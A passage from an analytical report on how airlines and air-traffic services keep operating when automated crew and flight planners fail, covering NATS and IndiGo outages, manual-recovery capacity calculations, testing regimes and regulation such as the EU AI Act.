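Controllers at London Area Control, which handles high-level traffic over England and Wales, lost some of their live flight data. They could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots, but they had to arrange handovers to neighbouring centres by hand. This added to their workload, so NATS reduced the number of aircraft in each sector. It handled 6,094 flights, 24% fewer than the forecast of about 8,000, compared with a shortfall of 26% in 2023. *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre that presumably refers to this failure.

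There is no sign that NATS had greatly expanded manual entry of flight plans in the meantime. The 2023 panel had asked it to review how it would keep traffic moving in a major failure. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) shows that NATS responded by reviewing its systems and creating a new job, Traffic Volume Manager. The CAA wanted further evidence before closing the recommendation, and the entry for it mentions no increase in the manual rate of 60 plans an hour. Aero Corner, an aviation website, reports that the CAA closed the last of the panel's recommendations on 19 June 2026, less than three months before the new failure.

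The September failure did not test that figure, because the extra manual work was in handovers. A large team trained to type in flight plans would probably have helped little. Two weeks later, a network fault at Prestwick probably led to 117 cancelled departures, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026). Three faults in different places required different manual work, but each time NATS had to reduce traffic to what people could handle. An operator should therefore first fund measures that help in most failures, such as a current list of crew positions and a well-practised way of cutting the timetable.

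### How many repairs an hour?

An airline can estimate the number of people it needs from four quantities. Let R be the repairs needed each hour and m the minutes that one attempt takes. Let w be the minutes in each hour that a person actually spends on repairs, and e the share of attempts that turn out to be wrong. One person makes w ÷ m attempts an hour, and a share 1 − e of them succeed, so the airline needs

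R × m ÷ (w × (1 − e))

people on duty. It also needs enough telephone lines and enough reliable data to keep them working.

A hypothetical airline has 60 departures an hour and eight people on duty who know how to repair crew assignments by hand. Each person spends 45 minutes of every hour on repairs, and each attempt takes 15 minutes. One attempt in five fails, usually because the crew is somewhere else or has too few duty hours left.

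| Limit | Attempts an hour | Correct repairs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people making three attempts each | 24 | 19.2 |
| Four telephone lines, with 12 minutes of calls per attempt | 20 | 16 |
| Airport staff who can confirm the position of 25 crews, with two crews per attempt | 12.5 | 10 |

The airline's manual-recovery capacity is 10 repairs an hour, the lowest of the three limits. Hiring more schedulers would not raise it. Doubling the number of crews that airport staff can confirm would raise it to 16, and the telephones would then be the limit.

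The next step is to find a timetable that this capacity can support. Suppose that in a severe storm half of all flights need a repair, which is 30 an hour. Cancelling flights leaves fewer to repair, and it also frees crews, so a smaller share of the remaining flights needs one. If that share falls in proportion to the timetable, and t is the part of the timetable that the airline still runs, the repairs needed each hour are

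60t × 0.5t = 30t².

| Timetable | Repairs needed an hour | Backlog with a capacity of 10 | Backlog with a capacity of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | Grows by 20 an hour | Grows by 14 an hour |
| 80% | 19.2 | Grows by 9.2 | Grows by 3.2 |
| 70% | 14.7 | Grows by 4.7 | Shrinks by 1.3 |
| 60% | 10.8 | Grows by 0.8 | Shrinks by 5.2 |
| 50% | 7.5 | Shrinks by 2.5 | Shrinks by 8.5 |

With better information about its crews, this airline could run 70% of its timetable instead of 50% without hiring more schedulers. But it should probably start below 70%. If 60 broken assignments are already waiting, clearing them takes 46 hours at 70% but only seven hours at 50%, so the airline recovers sooner by cutting deeply at first and then restoring flights.

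The result depends heavily on the error rate. If tired staff get 40% of attempts wrong instead of 20%, the original capacity falls from 10 repairs an hour to 7.5, and the backlog stops shrinking even with the timetable cut in half. The airline therefore needs enough people to rotate shifts. Keeping eight desks staffed day and night for a week takes 1,344 hours of work, or 34 people at 40 hours each. An airline that counts only the eight on duty may run out of rested staff on the second day.

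Managers should get the minutes and error rates by timing people on past disruptions. They should count only people who can do the whole job, since the terminals at Prestwick added no capacity in 2023 without trained staff to use them.

### What people need besides time

Recovering by hand first requires a recent record of where every crew and aircraft is, stored somewhere that does not depend on the planner. A record from the previous night is little more than a list of people to telephone, because crews and aircraft may have moved since. The record should include telephone numbers, and also duty start times so that schedulers can work out how much longer each pilot can work.

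A company can easily miss a gap in its backups, as the Danish shipping company Maersk did. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers across its network. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, reports that Maersk had three- to seven-day-old backups of most of its servers but none of its domain controllers, the machines that control what each user can access. One domain controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken that office offline before the attack.

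A smaller version of the same problem affected NATS in 2023. The first server to restart lacked the password database, so it could not verify an engineer's correct password. NATS says this contributed to a 26-minute delay. Staff expected to work by hand should therefore check that their logins, door passes and file permissions still work with the main systems off.

People also need rules they can apply quickly, because nobody can search several books of crew rules for every repair. An airline could prepare a one-page version that is stricter than the real rules but much simpler. For example, if the legal duty limit varies between 11 and 13 hours, the page could allow 11 for everyone. Schedulers would reject some crews who could legally fly, but they would make fewer mistakes and finish each repair faster. If the independent checker is still running, it can also test the repairs people make.

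Finally, schedulers have to reach the crews. Southwest's schedulers struggled to do this by telephone in December 2022. Text messages can replace many of those calls. If crew members reply with their location and the time they came on duty, schedulers need to call only those who have not answered and those they want to reassign. The message service has to be separate from the company's own network, or it may fail at the same time as the planner.

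### Paying for buffers before the trouble starts

Buffers reduce the number of repairs anyone has to make. Lufthansa's Schedule Optimizer adds them by penalizing tight turnarounds. In an invented example, 60% of an airline's flights arrive on time, 20% are 10 minutes late, 15% are 20 minutes late and 5% are an hour late. Each minute of delay that carries over to the next flight costs €100, and each minute of buffer costs €15 in aircraft time.

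| Buffer | Next flights delayed | Average delay carried over | Delay cost, used as the penalty | Delay cost plus buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 8 min | €800 | €800 |
| 10 min | 20% | 4 min | €400 | €550 |
| 20 min | 5% | 2 min | €200 | €500 |
| 60 min | 0% | 0 min | €0 | €900 |

Of these four, 20 minutes has the lowest penalty. With the penalty, an optimiser will keep the 20 minutes unless the aircraft can earn more by flying. This example leaves out the very long gaps that Lufthansa's penalty also favours.

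An aircraft that makes six flights a day has five turnarounds, so adding 20 minutes to each takes 100 minutes, roughly the time for one short flight. With the extra time, a delay carries over to 3 of every 60 departures instead of 24, which could decide whether the staff keep up on a day without the planner.

A planner failure every few years adds almost nothing to these averages, so buffers have to be justified by their benefits on ordinary days. Slack for aircraft also does not protect against a shortage of crews. Longer turnarounds would not have given IndiGo more standby pilots, so the objective needs a separate value for standby crews.

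### Do people forget how to do it?

Repairs will take longer if people rarely make them. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies of people who stopped using a skill. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. Repairing a schedule is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so the skill is among those more vulnerable to decay.

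Experienced professionals show a similar pattern. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and working out the next navigational step.

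The closest study to a dispatcher's work is *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* by Volz, Yang and colleagues (2016), on flight planning. Planning one flight is a much smaller job than repairing a network, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly dispatchers lose the ability to repair one.

Newer evidence from medicine suggests that the loss of skill can appear within months. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain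 some of the fall. The doctors were highly experienced, which suggests that long service may not protect a skill.

There is less evidence on which kind of practice works best. In the simulator study, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. This suggests that watching software work maintains a skill only if the person follows closely. Practice should also cover the whole task, because a dispatcher who only approves plans never has to find a crew, check its hours or telephone the captain.

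Each person could make two real repairs a week by hand on quiet days, before looking at the planner's answer. This routine is sensible but untested. At 15 minutes a repair, it would take a staff of 40 a total of 20 hours a week, or about half a full-time job. The independent checker can test the repairs before anyone uses them. The repairs also give the airline up-to-date figures for the minutes per repair and the error rate.

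### Manual working can last for weeks

Each of the two big British failures restricted traffic for hours. Companies that lose their systems to a cyberattack may have to work by hand for much longer, because they must rebuild the systems before trusting them again.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, said at Davos in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days after the attack, and that the volume of goods had dropped by only 20% while staff worked manually. Maersk estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million. Keeping 80% of the volume is impressive, although the figure is the company's own. It may also be a poor guide for airlines, because a crew's duty hours run out during a delay, while a container can usually wait two days on a quay.

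Three attacks in 2025 had longer effects:

- **Marks and Spencer**, the British retailer, stopped taking online orders on 25 April and resumed some of them on 10 June, more than six weeks later. In its annual results that May, it expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. It said that manual processes had added to food waste and logistics costs.
- **United Natural Foods**, a large American grocery wholesaler, took systems offline in early June and spent about three weeks restoring its main ordering and invoicing systems. In July it estimated the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million.
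- **Asahi**, the Japanese brewer, lost its ordering and shipping systems in Japan on 29 September. Its breweries were working again within days, but staff had to process orders by hand, and electronic ordering returned only in December.

These totals include lost sales and, in some cases, the cost of rebuilding computers, so none of them is the cost of manual working alone. They are still useful for judging duration. The invented airline needs 34 people to keep eight desks open for one week. Over six weeks, it must also allow for holidays, illness and the ordinary work those people have stopped doing.

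Asahi's experience also shows that physical work may recover long before information does. The company could make beer again quickly, but matching beer to orders took much longer. As with a reduced timetable, it resumed deliveries with a small range of products, starting with its best-known beer, and added others later.

### Is full manual capacity worth paying for?

The usual objection is that a second workforce kept in case the software fails is unaffordable. NATS estimated for the 2023 CAA panel that matching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff in the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million annually. It also expected more typing errors, which would create a safety risk. The panel accepted that the extra staffing was not justified on grounds of safety or cost.

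The cost argument against extra staff is weaker than it looks. If they could have prevented the whole loss of £75 million to £100 million, preventing one such failure every seven to nine years would have covered their cost. The software had been running for five years when it failed. NATS would have paid for the staff, but airlines bore about £65 million of the loss, so NATS had less reason to spend the money than the industry as a whole.

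Still, the panel was probably right. The staff could not have prevented the whole loss, and they would have helped with only one kind of failure. Calling the software's manufacturer sooner would also have been much cheaper. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer identified the solution within about 30 minutes. Calling two hours earlier might have shortened the failure by about that long.

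Operators can also keep partial capacity. The table compares three options for the invented airline, which has 1,080 flights a day, assuming that a failure lasts two days and each cancelled flight costs €40,000. The capacity costs are also invented.

| Option | Extra cost a year | Timetable during a failure | Cost of cancellations per failure | Yearly cost, one failure in 10 years | Yearly cost, one failure in 5 years |
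|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacity, 10 repairs an hour | €0 | 50% | €43.2m | €4.3m | €8.6m |
| Better crew information, 16 an hour | €0.5m | 70% | €25.9m | €3.1m | €5.7m |
| Full capacity, 36 an hour | €4.0m | 100% | €0 | €4.0m | €4.0m |

By the table's figures, partial capacity with a reduced timetable is the cheapest option if the planner fails once in ten years, and full capacity is the cheapest if it fails once in five. The two cost the same at about one failure every seven years. Full capacity is probably worse than the figures suggest, though, because a large team that hardly ever works together will make more mistakes, and staff may not cope with 36 repairs an hour. Partial capacity is better than the present arrangement at either failure rate, because €0.5 million a year buys a much larger timetable. An airline that does not know how often its planner will fail can therefore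 start with partial capacity.

A language-model agent that keeps the list of crew positions up to date might one day provide some of the extra capacity. But if the agent uses the same data, network or underlying model as the planner, it may fail at the same time, as the NATS backup did in 2023. The airline should not count such an agent as part of its manual-recovery capacity.

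## Testing the arrangement and meeting legal duties

An airline can have an independent checker, written fallback modes and a calculated manual-recovery capacity without knowing whether any of them will work in a storm. Five tests can show much of this in advance. They start with exercises that cannot disturb a flight and end with ones that could, so that the safe tests expose problems before the risky ones begin. The numbers in the table are suggestions, and each operator should set its own.

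| Test | Measure | Pass condition | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay past disruptions | Share of replays in which the planner delivers a legal plan in time, or warns that it cannot | All of 60 replays, at least 10 of them severe | That it can handle a disruption unlike the 60 |
| Run the planner beside current practice without acting on it | Share of its proposed changes that staff could have carried out when the plan was ready | 98% over eight weeks, with a known cause for every failure | That its plans stay sound on a very bad day, or once people act on them |
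| Insert known faults | Faults caught, and sound plans wrongly refused | The checker catches every breach of a written rule. Dispatchers catch 59 of 61 other faults and refuse at most 5% of sound plans | That anyone would catch a kind of fault nobody thought to insert |
| Remove the planner during an exercise | Correct repairs an hour, and minutes until someone orders a fallback mode | Enough repairs for the reduced timetable, on two different shifts | That staff could keep going for a week |
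| Rehearse the return to normal | Share of crews and aircraft whose recorded position matches a fresh count | 99% for two plans in a row before the planner may publish | That the return will go as well when crews have run out of duty hours |

### Replays and silent running

In a replay, the planner should receive the records as they stood at each minute of the original day, mistakes included. Archives often keep only the corrected version. If the crew system listed a crew in Denver at 14:00 and someone corrected this to Phoenix at 17:00, a replay that uses Phoenix from the start gives the planner an easier problem than staff faced. The operator should also withhold some disruptions from the developers, who might otherwise tune the planner to the test. Once the planner makes a different choice from that day's staff, the rest of the replay has to be simulated.

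A planner that fails in 5% of disruptions still has a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of passing 60 in a row. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against failure rates above 5%, but weak evidence against a rate of 2%. A language-model agent may also produce different plans from the same data, so each replay needs several runs.

Running the planner silently beside current practice tests it on live data, which avoids the problem of tidy archives. But most weeks are ordinary, and if severe disruptions occur at random twice a year on average, an eight-week trial has about a 74% chance of containing none. The planner also has to restart from the real situation every hour or so, because staff are following their own plan.

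### If dispatchers catch 18 of 20 faults

Testers take sound plans from past disruptions and insert faults into a few of them, such as a crew that is in another city, a missing school stop, or a hotel cost that lacks a zero. Faults that break written rules test the checker, and those the checker cannot detect should go to dispatchers. The tests should run in a simulator, because a fault in the live schedule could strand a crew.

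Suppose the dispatchers catch 18 of 20. The obvious estimate of their detection rate is 90%, but luck plays a large part in a test this small. If the true rate is p, the chance of catching 18 or more is

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰.

The chance of catching 18 or more faults falls to 2.5% when the true catch rate, p, is about 68%, so a much lower rate would make the result surprising. The chance of catching 18 or fewer falls to 2.5% when p is about 99%. The 95% confidence interval for p therefore runs from 68% to 99%, which means the dispatchers might miss as few as one fault in 80 or as many as nearly one in three.

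Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the range to 85% to 94%. To be 95% confident that its dispatchers catch at least 90%, an operator needs them to catch 29 out of 29, or 59 out of 61, which is the basis for the pass condition in the table.

These figures assume that every fault is equally hard to find and that one miss does not make another more likely, and neither assumption is quite true. If five of the 20 faults were outdated crew records and both misses were among them, people found three of those five, which is consistent with any detection rate from 15% to 95%. The operator should report results for each type of fault separately and test more faults of the types that people miss.

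The test also has to include many sound plans. A dispatcher who refused everything would catch every fault, and people probably look harder when a third of the plans are faulty than when one in 50 is. A test of 610 plans, 61 of them faulty, takes about 100 hours at ten minutes per plan, or two and a half hours for each of 40 staff. Spreading it over several months makes the workload manageable and lets the operator slip the plans into routine training.

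Gaube and colleagues describe three things that oversight can achieve, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and getting better results from the person and the system together than either would produce alone. Inserting faults tests only error detection. An operator can test whether the combination does better than either alone by giving the same replayed disruptions to the planner, to dispatchers without the planner, and to dispatchers with it.

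### Taking the planner away and bringing it back

Removing the planner tests whether people can take over. The exercise should also remove everything that would fail with the planner, such as the crew map and the shared login. It should use whoever is on shift, since a hand-picked team would overstate manual capacity. It should also run through a change of shift, when the outgoing staff have to explain repairs recorded only on paper. It is sensible to start with a simulated storm on a quiet night. An hour of live operation can follow, with the planner still running but hidden from staff, in case something goes wrong.

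Going back to the planner needs its own rehearsal because the planner's records do not yet include the changes staff made to the schedule by hand. Someone has to enter those changes, recount crews and aircraft, and compare the count with the updated records. Halfway through the rehearsal, the organiser can announce a second fault, like the one that stopped United's flights three days after the ground stop of November 2026.

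A passed test is no longer valid once the arrangement changes. A new crew agreement requires new fault tests, and a new timetable requires new replays. If the planner is a language-model agent, the supplier may replace the underlying model even when the airline has changed nothing, so the contract should require the supplier to notify the airline.

### What the United States and India required

Regulators have rarely asked for evidence of this kind. In December 2023 the US government imposed a $140 million civil penalty on Southwest for the breakdown a year earlier. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) lists the violations as slow refunds, missing or inaccurate flight notices, and customer service so overloaded that callers got a busy signal. The department also investigated whether Southwest had sold an unrealistic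 schedule, which federal law treats as unfair and deceptive. To get relief to passengers quickly, it closed that investigation without a finding, so the penalty covered only how the airline treated passengers after its schedule failed.

Southwest had to pay only $35 million of the penalty to the Treasury. It got a $33 million credit for frequent-flyer points it had given to affected passengers, and a $72 million credit for setting up a $90 million voucher scheme for passengers affected in the future.

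Two years later, the US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), dated 5 December, did address operations. It replaced the last $11 million instalment with a credit for the $112.4 million that Southwest had invested in its network operations control. Part of that money went into optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery, where the airline had failed. Southwest supplied documents and sworn statements to show that it had spent the money. The order cites the airline's rank among the ten largest US carriers as evidence that the spending had worked. Southwest ranked third for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The order mentions no test of the new software in a simulated or replayed disruption.

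*IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports that India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, fined IndiGo ₹222 million, of which ₹204 million was for 68 days of not complying with the new duty-hour rules. The DGCA also ordered the airline to pledge a bank guarantee of ₹500 million. IndiGo gets this back in phases, after the DGCA certifies reforms in four areas: leadership, staffing and fatigue management, digital systems and operational resilience, and board oversight. The regulator also told IndiGo to relieve the head of its operations control centre of his duties.

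The Indian conditions address the causes of the breakdown more directly, and they give IndiGo a reason to finish the work. But a regulator can certify a reform by reading a new policy or by watching staff run a shift without the planner, and the published accounts don't specify which the DGCA will do. The DGCA also had a lapse of its own to explain, since it could easily have counted IndiGo's captains before approving the winter schedule. Scroll.in's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions* reports that the airline turned out to have 65 fewer captains than the new rules required, and that the regulator would examine how IndiGo had been able to add 10% more flights for the winter without a check on whether it could comply.

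### Do good punctuality figures show readiness?

Nine good months show rather little about rare disruptions. Suppose a fragile airline breaks down once every five years on average and a robust one once every 50. The chance of having no breakdown in nine months is about 86% for the fragile airline and 98.5% for the robust one.

The Southwest order also compares unequal periods. The 2022 figures cover the whole year, including the first eleven days of the breakdown, while the 2025 figures stop in September, before the winter holidays. Even an airline that had changed nothing would probably have looked better in this comparison. The order also says that both measures had improved every year since 2023, and this objection does not apply to that claim.

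Punctuality is some evidence that an airline can handle a disruption, because buffers and quick repairs help on both ordinary days and terrible ones. Southwest recovered quickly from Winter Storm Fern in the month after the order, though its route network may explain that. But some preparations don't affect the monthly figures. An airline could stop practising manual recovery or let its backup crew list lapse without becoming less punctual until the planner failed. Better measures would be the number of crews the airline could not locate at the worst moment of a disruption, and the hours cancellation rates took to return to normal after the cause ended.

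The figures on who caused a delay are also changing. The US Department of Transportation's *Cause of Airline Delay and Cancellation Categories under Section 511(b)*, a final rule, removes ten kinds of event from the "Air Carrier" category, including cyberattacks on airlines that comply with security rules and unexpected failures of government systems. Crowell & Moring's *DOT Final Rule Narrows Airline Delay and Cancellation Reporting Obligation* explains that these events get their own category. Airlines will therefore appear to cause fewer delays even if their operations don't change.

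### Which rules reach a planner?

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk AI | Law, but the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the category that may include rostering | Suppliers must make oversight possible, and operators must give it to competent people with authority |
| European Commission guidelines on what is high-risk | Draft guidance | They bind nobody, but authorities will probably lean on them |
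| European aviation specifications for AI | Proposal | None yet |
| US rules on releasing flights and on dispatch centres | Law, in force | They govern individual flights and where dispatchers work |
| US airline resilience strategy | Bill | None unless Congress passes it |
| Indian limits on pilots' duty hours | Law, in force | Every roster must obey them, whatever software produced it |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

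Whether a planner counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it schedules. An operator with a conventional optimiser should first check whether it is an "AI system", because the Act's definition requires that the software infer how to produce its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk either as a safety component of certain regulated products or because it has a use listed in an annex to the Act.

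Critical infrastructure sounds like the closest listed use, but it is narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* gives its scope as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which leaves out airlines and railways. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that the draft excludes functions aimed at optimisation. A planner that only assigns aircraft to flights, or parcels to vans, is therefore probably not high-risk.

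Planners that assign people may count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the employment category covers software that allocates tasks on the basis of individual behaviour, traits or characteristics. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI* says the Commission presumes that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk. There is a decent argument that a planner falls outside the category if it picks a captain because she is in Prague with six hours of duty left. A planner that predicts from past behaviour who will call in sick or accept overtime almost certainly falls inside it. The same distinction would apply to planners that assign a delivery company's drivers.

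An airline cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a dispatcher approve each roster. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but Cuatrecasas reports that a system that produces a specific recommendation is not preparatory, and a planner mostly makes recommendations. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a buyer can check the registration. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

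Aviation is handled separately. The AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is drafting. EASA proposed general specifications in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate them into the rules for particular areas of aviation. The Act does not seem to single out airline control centres, but EASA wants a framework that can extend to areas the Act doesn't single out.

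EASA's guidance still helps an airline anticipate what a regulator will ask. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. That is a good reason to have an independent checker, although a checker alone would not amount to full verification. The paper also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. Inserting faults and running an exercise without the planner would test this better than reviewing a job description.

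In the United States, no law requires an airline to show that it can recover from a failure of its planner. The US Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024), which renewed the FAA's powers, orders airlines to offer customer service at all hours and to have policies on paying for hotels and meals. On resilience, it only orders the Government Accountability Office to study how well airlines prepare for storms, floods, heat and other natural hazards. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats' *FAA 2024 Section by Section* explains that the law also bars licensed flight dispatchers from working outside a designated centre unless the FAA allows it or there is an emergency. An airline that plans to use a backup site should therefore settle the site's status beforehand.

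Two months after that law passed, and days after the CrowdStrike outage, two House Democrats proposed a stronger duty. The current version, the US House of Representatives' *Ensuring Airline Resiliency to Reduce Delays and Cancellations Act* (2025), would require airlines to write and update a resilience strategy. Each strategy would have to cover whether the airline's staffing models and crew-scheduling systems could cope with a disruption, and the Government Accountability Office would later audit the strategies' effectiveness. A House committee approved the bill by 57 votes to 7 in June 2025. FastDemocracy's *Ensuring Airline Resiliency to Reduce Delays and Cancellations Act* (2025) lists no later action.

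The bill would not require the government to approve the strategies. US airlines already have a stricter duty on a smaller problem. Every three years, the US Department of Transportation reviews their plans for passengers stuck in aircraft on the tarmac, and the plans need its approval.
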